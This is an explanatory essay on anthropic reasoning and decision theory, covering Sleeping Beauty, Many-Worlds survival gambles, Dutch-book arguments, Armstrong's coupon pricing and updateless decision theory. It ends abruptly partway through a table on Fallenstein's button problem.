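Adam Elga introduced the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to the philosophical literature in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

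Halfers say that when Sleeping Beauty wakes, her credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2, because she was 50% confident on Sunday and has learned nothing new about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. In *A thirder and an Everettian* (2008), Papineau and Durà-Vilà reported that the overwhelming majority of philosophers were thirders and that David Lewis was the only definite halfer they knew of in print.

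Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty also has dreams, in which she is 50% confident of heads. When she then learns that the researchers have woken her today, her confidence falls below 50%, by principles that Lewisian halfers accept.

The answers correspond to three more general rules for reasoning from one's own existence, which DiGiovanni (2024) defines in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. For a given hypothesis, let N be the number of observers who have the agent's evidence if it is true, and T the total number of observers if it is true. An observer is a single moment of experience, so Beauty's two wakings count as two observers. Under each rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of every hypothesis by the factor shown and then rescales the results to add up to one.

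| Rule | Factor | Beauty's confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | N | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling assumption | N/T | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Minimal self-sampling | 1 if N is above zero, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |

Under self-sampling, Beauty's confidence in heads depends on which other observers exist. If her wakings during the experiment are the only observers, N/T is 1 for both heads and tails, and her confidence stays at 1/2. If her Sunday self also counts, N/T is 1/2 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so her confidence is 3/7. With billions of other observers, it is very close to 1/3.

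DiGiovanni traces the difference between the first two rules to a disagreement over how likely the agent was to exist. Assuming that the agent was sure to exist in any world with the right conditions leads to the self-sampling assumption, while assuming that a world with more observers was more likely to contain the agent leads to the self-indication assumption.

Minimal self-sampling gives Tegmark's answer. Under Many-Worlds, someone is certain to survive with the agent's evidence, so the theory's prior weight is unchanged, while the weight of collapse is multiplied by 1/1,024. But the rule also has the unwelcome result that any sequence of harmless tosses favors Many-Worlds, because under Many-Worlds every sequence is certain to have an observer.

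The self-indication assumption leaves the odds unchanged if N counts observers by branch weight, because the survivors' total weight under Many-Worlds and the expected number of survivors with a single future are both 1/1,024. In the earlier case of the digit of π, this rule raises the waking successor's credence from 10% to 93%, whereas minimal self-sampling leaves it at 10%.

The ordinary self-sampling assumption gives the same results as Mallah in both of his cases. In a large population, the survivors make up almost the same tiny share of all observers on either theory. For the lone observer, how strongly survival favours Many-Worlds depends on how long they live afterwards. If they live as long after the ten rounds as before, the factor is only about 2. If they live a hundred times as long, it is about 92, and it approaches 1,024 as their later life gets longer, which is why Mallah specifies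 a long life.

### Beauty among the branches

Peter Lewis argues in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007) that supporters of Many-Worlds have to be halfers. He begins with a simpler case without a coin, in which the researchers are certain to wake Beauty on both days. He compares her to a blindfolded person whose branch has just divided in a fair spin measurement. In each case, two later selves continue the original person's mental life. Neither remembers the other's experiences or knows which of the two they are.

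People treat the two cases differently beforehand, though. A supporter of Many-Worlds assigns a probability of 1/2 to seeing up, in line with the Born rule. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will wake on Monday and certain that she will wake on Tuesday. Lewis sees no good reason for this difference. If Beauty's approach is right in both cases, Many-Worlds conflicts with the Born rule and is untenable. If the Many-Worlds supporter's approach is right in both, Beauty should think of Monday and Tuesday as if a second coin decided between them. In the full puzzle she would then expect one waking however the first coin landed, so waking would not be evidence about that coin, and her credence in heads would stay at 1/2.

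Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that the two cases feel alike to the agent but differ in what happens. Both of Beauty's wakings take place in one branch, so she can be certain of both. Supporters of Many-Worlds need probabilities below 1 only for outcomes in different branches. They concede that Vaidman's account might help Lewis, because it bases the probabilities before a measurement on the successors' ignorance after it. But they would take this as a reason to prefer another account of probability, and they note that Vaidman himself is a thirder. Lewis defended his argument in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008), and they answered in *Reply to Lewis* (2008) that he underestimated how much metaphysics matters in deciding how confident people should be.

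Branch weights support Papineau and Durà-Vilà. Carroll's blog post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) gives each possible observer a probability equal to the weight of their branch divided by the sum of the weights of all the observers. These weights can add up to more than one because a branch may contain several observers, perhaps at different times. If Beauty's coin is a fair quantum coin, all three possible wakings have a weight of 1/2, so each gets a probability of 1/3, as thirders say. Now suppose that after tails, a second quantum coin determines whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. This divides the weight of tails between the two wakings, giving each 1/4, while the waking after heads still has 1/2. Beauty should then be 50% confident of heads, as halfers say.

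Counting observers by branch weight also prevents the self-indication assumption from favouring Many-Worlds just because the theory contains so many observers. Ordinary branching divides an observer's weight but leaves the total unchanged. If each branch counted fully, every quantum coin toss would double the number of observers, and the assumption would make Many-Worlds almost certain before anyone had looked at the evidence.

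### A pair of bets that always loses

In 2010, the philosopher Rachael Briggs published a set of bets to show how an evidential agent who reasons like a thirder can lose money for certain. DiGiovanni gives this version, in which ε is a tiny sum that makes each bet slightly favourable.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | +15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| At each waking | −20 + ε | +5 + ε |
| Total if Beauty accepts every time | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

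On Sunday, everyone agrees that the coin is fair. The first bet is worth 1.5ε, so Beauty accepts it. When she wakes, she uses the self-indication assumption and is 1/3 confident of heads. She also knows that if the coin landed tails, she faces the same choice on both days in exactly the same state of mind, and will choose the same way. Accepting now is therefore evidence that she accepts on the other day as well. As an evidential agent, she counts both payments:

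V(accept) = 1/3 · (−20 + ε) + 2/3 · 2 · (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

This is slightly more than zero, so she accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins 15 on the first bet and loses 20 on the second. If it landed tails, she loses 15 and then wins 5 twice. Either way, she ends up 5 − 3ε poorer.

An egoist who counts only the present waking gets a different answer:

V(accept) = 1/3 · (−20 + ε) + 2/3 · (5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε

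This is a loss of about 3.3, so the egoist declines and avoids the trap. The egoist shares Beauty's beliefs and decision theory but doesn't care about the payment on the other day.

Whether an egoist should ignore the other payment depends on who receives it. If all the money goes into one account that Beauty will live on afterwards, both payments benefit the same later self. An egoist who cares about that later self has to count both, and so falls into the trap. Counting only the present waking makes sense if Beauty spends each day's winnings before she goes back to sleep, or if tails produces two copies of her with separate accounts, neither of whom is the other's successor.

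The sure loss also depends on both the belief and the decision theory. An evidential agent who counts both payments but stays at 1/2 values the second bet at about −5 and declines. So does a causal thirder, who values it at about −3.3 because accepting today does not cause anyone to accept on another day. A causal agent who stays at 1/2 is vulnerable to a different set of bets, which the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004. The first bet loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the later one wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails, again with a tiny bonus each time. This agent accepts them all and loses about 5 however the coin lands.

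Survivors of a fatal gamble can face a similar choice. Suppose an ordinary coin lands where the agent cannot see it. After heads, a quantum event kills the agent in half of the branches by weight, and after tails nothing happens. Any survivor may then take a bet that loses 3 if the coin landed heads and wins 1 if it landed tails. By the self-indication assumption, the survivor is 1/3 confident of heads. An egoist values the bet at

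1/3 · (−3) + 2/3 · 1 = −1/3

and declines. Now take an evidential agent who cares equally about everyone in the same position and knows that they will all decide alike. This agent also multiplies each payment by the weight of the survivors who receive it:

1/3 · 0.5 · (−3) + 2/3 · 1 · 1 = +1/6

They accept, although before the coin toss they would have valued the same plan at 1/2 · 0.5 · (−3) + 1/2 · 1 · 1 = −1/4. The egoist avoids this inconsistency because the survivors in other branches are not the egoist's successors. An all-branch egoist who planned ahead would also have decided to decline.

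### Counting the evidence twice

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that the evidential agent's mistake in such cases is to use the same evidence twice. As DiGiovanni reports it, Christiano imagines that he is 50% confident of a mathematical statement and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator displays "true", and he thinks he should clearly now bet at 99%. At that probability, a bet that wins 1 dollar if the statement is true and loses 1,000 dollars if it is false would be very bad.

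Suppose, though, that he has many copies who face the same choice, as he would under Many-Worlds, and that he cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and if it is false, only 1% do. An evidential agent who first updates to 99% and then adds up what those copies would receive values the bet, per copy, at

0.99 · 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 0.01 · 1,000 ≈ +0.88

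The calculator's result has now counted once in the agent's confidence and again in the number of copies who bet. An agent who leaves out the first step and keeps the prior of 50% gets

0.5 · 0.99 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.01 · 1,000 ≈ −4.5

Christiano concludes that evidential agents should not update on what they observe before calculating expected utility, because the calculation already takes the evidence into account.

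This argument is persuasive for an agent who values every copy's winnings equally and whose copies all make the same choice. Christiano states the first condition. An egoist who cares only about their own winnings values the bet at 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 1,000 = −9.01 after updating, and correctly declines. Without updating, they would assign zero value to an even-odds bet on the calculator's result, even though it is a good bet. Egoists therefore need to update, which is the step Christiano wants to remove.

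DiGiovanni makes a related point with a case adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Ten people are in a room, and a fair coin decides who gets a red jacket. On heads, one person chosen at random gets a jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet that, for example, wins 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. An egoist who sees their red jacket but still gives heads a probability of 1/2 values the bet at 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and accepts. Before the toss, they would have valued the plan of accepting at 1/20 · 5 − 1/2 · 1 = −0.25. An egoist who uses the self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/11, values the bet at 5/11 − 10/11 = −5/11 and declines, as they would have planned before the toss.

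According to DiGiovanni, even an agent who cares about the others can go wrong by not updating. In a case the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published in 2017, the wakings differ in some irrelevant detail. The agent makes the same choice at each waking, but because the evidence is not exactly the same, minimal self-sampling no longer prevents double counting, and a sure loss is possible again.

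### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni objects more broadly that beliefs should not depend on values or decision theory. If Beauty had to avoid Briggs's bets by changing her beliefs, her confidence in heads would depend on whether she was an evidential agent and how much she cared about her other waking. He knows of no other subject where people should adjust their beliefs this way. He thinks the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions have independent support, although he has some sympathy for minimal self-sampling.

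He also denies that Briggs's bets reveal a mistake. If Beauty can make a binding commitment on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on yet, she will commit to accepting only the first bet. If she can't, she has to decide when she wakes, and by then the second bet is favourable according to her evidence. He sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. He compares this with the philosopher Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", on which an agent's rationality at one time does not depend on consistency with their choices at other times.

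This answers the charge that Beauty's beliefs are irrational, but if she counts both wakings, she still faces an expected loss. On Sunday, she can foresee that she will accept the second bet unless she commits not to, and she values that bet at about −5. She would therefore pay almost 5 to bind herself. Turning down the first bet would not help, because she expects to lose money on the second. She is like the survivors-only egoist who would pay to close a lottery they would later want to enter, except that her confidence in heads changes, not whom she counts as a successor.

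Another difficulty is what critics call managing the anthropic news. Suppose an agent has a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning and arranges for 1,000 copies of themselves to wake up if it wins, but only one person if it loses. Under the self-indication assumption, anyone who wakes should be about 91% confident, before hearing the result, that the ticket has won. An evidential agent who regards that as good news has a reason to set up the copying, although the copying doesn't affect the draw. DiGiovanni finds this counterintuitive but groups it with older objections to evidential decision theory, some of whose consequences he is prepared to accept.

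## How altruists choose in the same situations

A survivors-only egoist can ignore the branches in which they die because nobody they care about is alive there. Most people, however, care about someone who would outlive them in those branches. Turchin imagines a mother who needs 1,000 dollars to pay for her child's cure. She could enter a lottery that kills her if she loses. If she wins in a tenth of the branches by weight, she can pay for the cure in those branches, but in the other nine tenths she dies and her child goes without it.

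Suppose the child's welfare is 100 with both, 40 with a mother but no cure, and 10 with neither. If the mother follows EDT and cares only about her child, then

V(decline) = 40

V(fatal lottery) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

V(ordinary lottery) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46

The altruist would accept a free ticket for the ordinary lottery and refuse the fatal one. Like an all-branch egoist, she would choose the same way in a world with a single future.

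Turchin calls values like hers "world-caring". He thinks most evolved human values are of this type, because evolution favours those who have descendants in the largest share of possible worlds.

Few parents care only about their child. Under O'Brien's narrower premise, a mother can average her own experiences over only the branches where she survives, and her child's over every branch. Suppose her own life is worth 100 to her, winning adds 10, and she weighs her child's welfare equally with her own. Entering the fatal lottery is then worth 110 + 19 = 129 and declining is worth 100 + 40 = 140, so she still refuses. She would enter only if she gave her child's welfare less than about half the weight of her own.

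### A gamble that ends all life

The mother refuses because her child would outlive her in the branches where she dies. But suppose a gamble ends all life in half of the branches by weight and raises everyone's welfare from 100 to 110 in the rest. In the branches where life ends, nobody is left to grieve or go without a cure.

An altruist who takes the total view adds up everyone's welfare. For each person now alive, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55, compared with 100 for declining, so this altruist refuses. An altruist who takes the average view might instead average over everyone alive afterwards, across all the branches:

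V(average) = (0.5 × 110) / 0.5 = 110

This altruist uses the same arithmetic as the egoist who counts only survivors, and so also accepts. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* notes the resemblance and attributes both views to the same confusion.

The blog post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* treats a similar resemblance as an argument for the average view. Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't mind how utility is spread among their future selves, much as an average utilitarian doesn't mind how welfare is spread among people. The post acknowledges that populations can change in size, which is what happens in a fatal gamble. Expected utility divides by the total weight of all the branches, which is always one, while the average view divides by the weight of the people who are left. The analogy therefore works only when the number of people is fixed, and then the total and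 average views rank outcomes the same way.

The average altruist could also average within each branch first, then combine the results by weight. But the average in an empty branch is undefined (0/0). Tarsney and Thomas (2024) set empty worlds aside in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* because some theories, including average utilitarianism, do not evaluate them. An altruist who gave the empty branch a value of zero would get 55 and refuse.

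A more common version of the average view, which *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* starts from, averages lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, including the victims of the gamble. If a full life is worth 100, an improved one 110 and one that the gamble cuts short 50, the average for people now alive is 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 50 = 80 with the gamble and 100 without it, so this altruist also refuses.

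Past people also count, and they would probably be enough to change the answer even if the victims were left out of the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a large enough population is unaffected by a choice, the average view agrees with a critical-level view. On a critical-level view, an extra person makes the world better only if their welfare is above a certain level, which here is the average welfare of the unaffected population. If that average is c, the altruist compares 0.5 × (110 − c) with 100 − c, and refuses if c is below 90.

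The altruist can refuse even when the unaffected population is smaller than the present one. If c is 50, the altruist refuses as long as there have been more than a quarter as many past people as present people. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives figures of about 100 billion humans who have ever lived and 7 billion alive today. An average altruist who counts the past should therefore refuse unless past lives were nearly as good as present ones.

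The same paper describes another way average altruists can end up acting like egoists. In a populous world, one person can hardly change the average, so unlikely hypotheses in which few people exist can dominate the calculation. The extreme case is solipsism, the hypothesis that only the agent exists. Ava, an average utilitarian, gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and otherwise believes that 10¹⁸ beings have welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. Helping them raises the average by 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹², whereas helping herself raises it by 1 if solipsism is true, for an expected gain of about 10⁻⁹. So she helps herself, although she cares equally about everyone. The paper leaves open whether this refutes the average view, shows that the view needs its own decision theory, or supports egoism.

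The total view is hard to accept if an altruist counts branches instead of weighting them, because almost any benefit would then be worth postponing and almost any harm worth suffering early. *Ethics in Many Worlds* gives the example of a choice between five hours at a spa today and two hours in ten days. If every world became ten worlds each day, the later visit would provide 20 billion hours of enjoyment across all the branches.

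The essay's author accepts that the ordinary advice probably applies again if branches have a weight whose total stays constant. But people in a branch of tiny weight feel as much as anyone else, and the author finds it strange that their experiences should matter less. One reader replies that weight is a way of counting experiences, not a property of each one. Utilitarians already multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, and in a branching world they would multiply by weight instead. This view seems better, especially since there is no definite number of branches.

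### What a coupon is worth

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives a more systematic account of how an agent's values affect their bets. He uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in which a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks what the highest price x is that they should pay.

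An altruist who adds up everyone's winnings expects two people to gain 1 − x on tails and one person to lose x on heads:

V(total) = 1/2 · 2(1 − x) + 1/2 · (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive if x is below 2/3. An altruist who averages the winnings gets

V(average) = 1/2 · (1 − x) + 1/2 · (−x) = 1/2 − x

and pays at most 1/2. These prices match the bets that people would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but Armstrong derives them without asking how confident anyone should be of tails. He uses only the fair odds of the coin, the agent's values and the fact that identical people will decide alike.

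Selfish agents are more complicated. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, either of them may be the one who exists. Here is how Sleeping Beauty would rate buying the coupon with different values:

| World | Chance | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
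| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, so she ignores Snow White's losses. Her expected gain is 1/4 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4, half the total altruist's, and she pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. On heads, that is the only person who exists, whichever body they have. On tails, she cares only about herself, not her double. Her expected gain is the same as the average altruist's, so she pays up to 1/2.

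Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. An altruist includes everyone, but a selfish agent has to decide who counts as "me", and different answers lead to different prices. Even the most selfish agent must care about some later version of themselves, or they would have no reason to choose anything. He doubts that selfishness is stable, because selfish agents would have a motive to change their definition of it if they could. He also thinks that philosophers should start from what the agent cares about and work out a useful idea of identity from that, rather than start from a theory of identity and deduce what a selfish agent wants.

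The survivors-only egoist faces a similar choice of definition, but it does not affect the coupon decision. Suppose the physically selfish Beauty left out the world where only Snow White exists and rescaled the other two. Her highest price would still be 2/3, because buying a coupon changes nobody's chance of existing. Rescaling matters in the fatal lottery because entering removes successors.

The price an average altruist will pay also depends on how many other people are included. If there are Ω other people whose welfare the coupons do not affect, the highest price the altruist will pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 1/2 with nobody else and about 0.65 with ten others, and it approaches the total altruist's 2/3 as the number grows. Outsiders moved the average altruist towards a critical-level view in the extinction gamble for much the same reason.

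Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory to extend these results to people who are not identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could make, such as "we will both choose alike". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason in the same way and choose alike, so that linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone willing to do the same, then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outside observer would give.

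Armstrong considers his theory closer to EDT than to CDT, though it has different foundations. An evidential total altruist who was 50% confident of tails would also pay 2/3, because buying one coupon is evidence that any double buys one too. A causal altruist who was two-thirds confident of tails would pay the same price, so no one could tell from their bets alone what either believed.

His prices for selfish agents also assume that agents whose linked choices have the same payoffs should decide the same way. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this is really evidential reasoning, but he answers that selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed the rule.

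### Similar agents in other branches

Without a predictor, evidential and causal agents gave the fatal lottery the same value. That comparison left out other agents who might be making a similar choice. Under EDT, an agent's act is evidence about what similar agents do, even in places the agent cannot affect. There are a great many such agents if Many-Worlds is true or if the universe is sufficiently large.

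Suppose a fair quantum coin was flipped ten times yesterday. There are now 1,024 branches of equal weight, and in each, the agent or a counterpart must choose today whether to do something that produces 10 units of welfare. If the counterparts are certain to choose alike, an evidential altruist who does it learns that it also happens in the other 1,023 branches, so the act is worth 10,240 units in total, counting each branch equally. If the agent's choice is weaker evidence, and raises the probability that each counterpart does the same by only one percentage point, the act is still worth 10 × (1 + 0.01 × 1,023) ≈ 112 units.

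An egoist values the act at 10 if they are the one who benefits. Their counterparts separated from them yesterday and are not their successors, so the counterparts' gains don't count. The value might rise slightly, because the act is also evidence about how the egoist's successors will behave in similar situations later.

Armstrong's treatment of Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" case has the same structure. One theory of physics implies a small universe with one philosopher, and another implies a large universe with a trillion trillion of them. If the theories are equally likely, a selfish philosopher should bet on the large universe only at even odds, because they win just one bet if the universe is large. A total altruist should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all the other philosophers win too.

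Multiplying every outcome by the same factor does not change which act is best. In the extinction gamble, a total altruist loses 45 units per person by accepting, and counterparts who also accept only add to the loss. But the multiplication can change a decision if the agent is unsure which decision theory to follow. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a moral version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and is otherwise empty. By EDT, taking only B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By CDT, taking both is better by one life.

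An altruist who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and who weights each theory's stakes by that confidence, would take both boxes, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. Now suppose there are 1,025 other agents in similar situations, and the altruist's taking one box makes it 1% more likely that each of them does the same. The evidential difference becomes 8.8 × (1 + 10.25) = 99 lives. The weighted stakes are then equal, and with any more such agents the altruist would take one box. If the boxes contained comforts for the agent instead of cures, an egoist's evidential difference would remain 8.8, and the egoist would still take both.

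MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have shown that people should hedge between decision theories in this way. Agents who should be uncertain about decision theories should presumably also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, which could lead to an infinite regress. Correlation can also lower the stakes. In another of their cases, an agent chooses for a good charity while an "evil twin" makes the same choice for a harmful one, with half as much money involved. This reduces the evidential difference from $9,600 to $4,800. They think such cases are rare, because if an agent's choices match one other person's, they probably match many other people's too.

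A more serious possibility is that many agents tend to do the opposite. If there were as many of them as there are similar agents, EDT would give no reason to prefer either act in the moral Newcomb problem. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an agent with no reason to think they are special should expect more agents to act like them than to do the opposite.

### Evidential altruists and risk

Correlation may also remove an altruist's reasons for caution. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) compares rescuing one person for certain with spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1/37 chance of saving 38 people. The spin saves more people on average, about 1.03, but a cautious altruist would choose the certain rescue. One way to represent this caution is to set utility equal to the square root of the number saved. The certain rescue then has a utility of 1, and the spin has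 an expected utility of √38/37, or about 0.17.

Under EDT, though, an altruist who chooses the wheel learns that many similar agents choose it too. With 1,000 independent spins, the law of large numbers makes the total number of rescues likely to be close to its average of 1,027. The expected square root of that total is about 31.9, compared with 31.6 for 1,000 certain rescues, so the cautious altruist now prefers the wheel.

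With finitely many agents, the effect doesn't hold for every altruist. The more cautious the altruist, the more agents the effect requires, and altruists with some utility functions remain cautious however many agents there are. In his main argument, Wilkinson therefore assumes that the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, and contains infinitely many agents making the same choice. Either option then produces infinite value, so he compares them over larger and larger regions of space and time. With probability 1, the option with the higher expected value eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, so even a very cautious altruist should prefer it.

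Wilkinson limits this conclusion to moral choices, because someone making a purely self-interested choice can ignore distant events. An all-branch egoist can therefore be as cautious as they like about the fatal lottery. But if the extinction gamble raised welfare to 210 in the surviving half, its expected value would be 105 for each person, and an evidential altruist who accepted Wilkinson's argument would have to take it over a certain 100.

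Under Many-Worlds, a single spin of a quantum roulette wheel definitely saves 38 people in branches with 1/37 of the weight, so an altruist who knows the weights has no risk to avoid. They might still dislike the unevenness between branches, as Price suggested someone could. But with enough independent spins in different places, the total number saved is close to the average in branches with nearly all of the weight, so most of this unevenness disappears too.

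One objection is that an act provides no extra evidence about other agents once the agent knows their own desires. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also resemble each other in how they respond to their desires, which an agent discovers only by choosing. One could also resist the argument by denying that distant events matter as much as nearby ones, but he finds this hard to defend. He recognises that someone who finds it absurd to ignore risk could treat the argument as a reason to reject EDT.

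The assumption that the gambles are independent is more vulnerable. Wilkinson allows some dependence between them, provided that it fades with distance. This is reasonable for roulette wheels but not for uncertainty about the laws of nature. The machine that might trigger vacuum decay, for example, is either fatal everywhere or safe everywhere. A million similar agents share one risk, which does not average out, so a cautious altruist can still refuse to turn the machine on.

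### Helping agents with other values

Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that evidential altruists should also change whom they help. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the others 2 dollars, while defecting gives the player 5 dollars. Each player therefore gets 38 dollars if everyone cooperates but only 5 if everyone defects. Defecting earns a player 5 dollars more than cooperating, whatever the others do, but an evidential player treats their own cooperation as evidence that the others will cooperate too.

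Egoists who follow EDT can cooperate too, because each player cares only about their own bank account and the other players' choices pay into it. Nothing an agent does in one branch can pay into an account in another, so an egoist has no such reason to cooperate with agents in other branches. But an altruist who cares about what happens in those branches does have a reason to cooperate with the agents there.

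In Oesterheld's main example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. They can reduce it further, for a gain of 1, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with different values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of interesting things but also of suffering, which they could relieve with little loss to their own goals. If the first agent creates the flourishing society, that is evidence that the second will relieve the suffering. Suppose that relief is worth 100 to the first agent. Creating the society is then the better choice by the first agent's own values if it raises the probability that the second agent relieves the suffering by more than one percentage point.

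Oesterheld recommends that all such agents promote the same weighted sum of their values. They need not help only those who can return the help, because the agents who benefit from a choice may be different from the ones whose help it is evidence of. But an agent can benefit others only if they care about what happens in its part of the multiverse, so it cannot benefit egoists elsewhere. Oesterheld's use of "multiverse" includes Many-Worlds branches.

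Causal decision theorists reject the first step. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* argued that the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same structure as Hofstadter's, is two Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he thought the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma was to defect.

Even people who accept EDT may doubt how much cooperation is possible, because agents with different values have to agree on how to divide the benefits without ever communicating. Armstrong treats this as an unsolved problem and his own theory as incomplete without an agreed method of division. Oesterheld thinks people can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, for example from how evolution and culture shape values.

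Suitable partners among the branches are also hard to find. Counterparts who separated from the agent yesterday will probably decide alike, but they already share the agent's values, so there is little to trade. Agents with very different values are more likely to live in branches that separated long ago, and the agent has less reason to think that they reason the same way. Oesterheld answers that how well someone reasons about decisions is largely independent of what they value, so an agent devoted to art could still think about cooperation much as an agent devoted to reducing suffering does.

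## How an updateless agent chooses

Armstrong worked out what altruists should pay for a coupon without asking how confident they were about the coin. Updateless decision theory takes a similar approach to every choice, judging policies from the agent's standpoint before it has observed anything. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 while trying to work out what people may infer from their own existence.

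### The simple updateless rule

In *SUDT* (2014), Benja Fallenstein reduces the theory to a short procedure:

1. List the possible worlds and give each a prior probability.
2. List the situations in which the agent might have to choose, and the acts open to them in each. A situation includes everything the agent can see and remember at the time.
3. List the policies. A policy assigns an act to every situation.
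4. Work out the outcome of each policy in every world, and give it a utility.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior probabilities.

The value of a policy π is therefore

V(π) = Σ P(ω) · U(ω, π)

where P(ω) is the prior probability of the world ω, and U(ω, π) is the utility of what happens there if the agent follows π. The probabilities stay the same whatever the agent sees. Observations still matter, because a policy can prescribe different acts in different situations. When a choice matters only through what it causes, an updateless agent acts just as if they had updated.

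One of Fallenstein's examples shows how the two can differ. A powerful being called Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. Humanity flourishes if the coin lands heads and everyone says H, or it lands tails and the one person says T. Otherwise, Omega destroys the world.

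Anyone who hears the question has strong evidence of heads. The prior probability that the coin lands heads and they hear the question is 0.001, compared with 0.999 × 0.000001 for tails, so they should be about 99.9% confident of heads. They also know that the others will reason as they do, so if they act on that belief, everyone says H. But this policy saves humanity only if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 0.001. If n people have a policy of saying T, the probability of a good outcome is 0.999 · n/1,000,000. This reaches 0.999 when they all do, so an updateless agent says T. Fallenstein agrees that 99.9% is the right belief about the coin and objects only to using it in the calculation of what to say, which is much like Christiano's complaint about counting evidence twice.

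### Two rules that update

Fallenstein compares this rule with two that depend on whether the agent is there to choose. Let m(ω, π) be 1 if the agent faces the choice in the world ω when following the policy π, and 0 if not. Naive updating treats facing the choice as evidence:

V(naive) = Σ P(ω) · m(ω, π) · U(ω, π) / Σ P(ω) · m(ω, π)

"Pseudo-Bayesian" choice keeps the prior probabilities but gives a utility of zero to any world where the chooser does not exist:

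V(pseudo) = Σ P(ω) · m(ω, π) · U(ω, π)

If the policy doesn't affect m, the denominator in the first formula is the same for every policy, so the two rules always agree. Pseudo-Bayesian choice can therefore look like updating, described as indifference to worlds one is not in.

These formulas resemble the two egoists' valuations, with m in place of survival. But m depends on whether someone is there to make the choice, while the egoists' valuations depend on who is alive after it. In the fatal lottery the agent is certain to be there to choose, so m is always 1 and all three rules give the same answer. They can give different answers when the policy affects who gets to choose.

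### The button problem

In Fallenstein's button problem, Omega put the agent and some friends into suspended animation in 2014 and wakes them in 2100. Omega, who is very good at predicting people's choices, hands the agent a box with a button. Pressing it costs a small fine and does nothing else. (The original penalty is much harsher, but a fine is enough to make the point.)

Omega explains that the agent would have received the button only if humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that the agent would press it, or if humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that the agent would not. In any other case, the agent would have woken without a button.

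Suppose humanity had an even chance of flourishing and Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time. Flourishing has a utility of 1,000, extinction has a utility of 0, and the fine reduces utility by 1.

| World | Prior | Policy of pressing | Policy of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, prediction right | 0.495 | button, 999 | no button, 1,000 |
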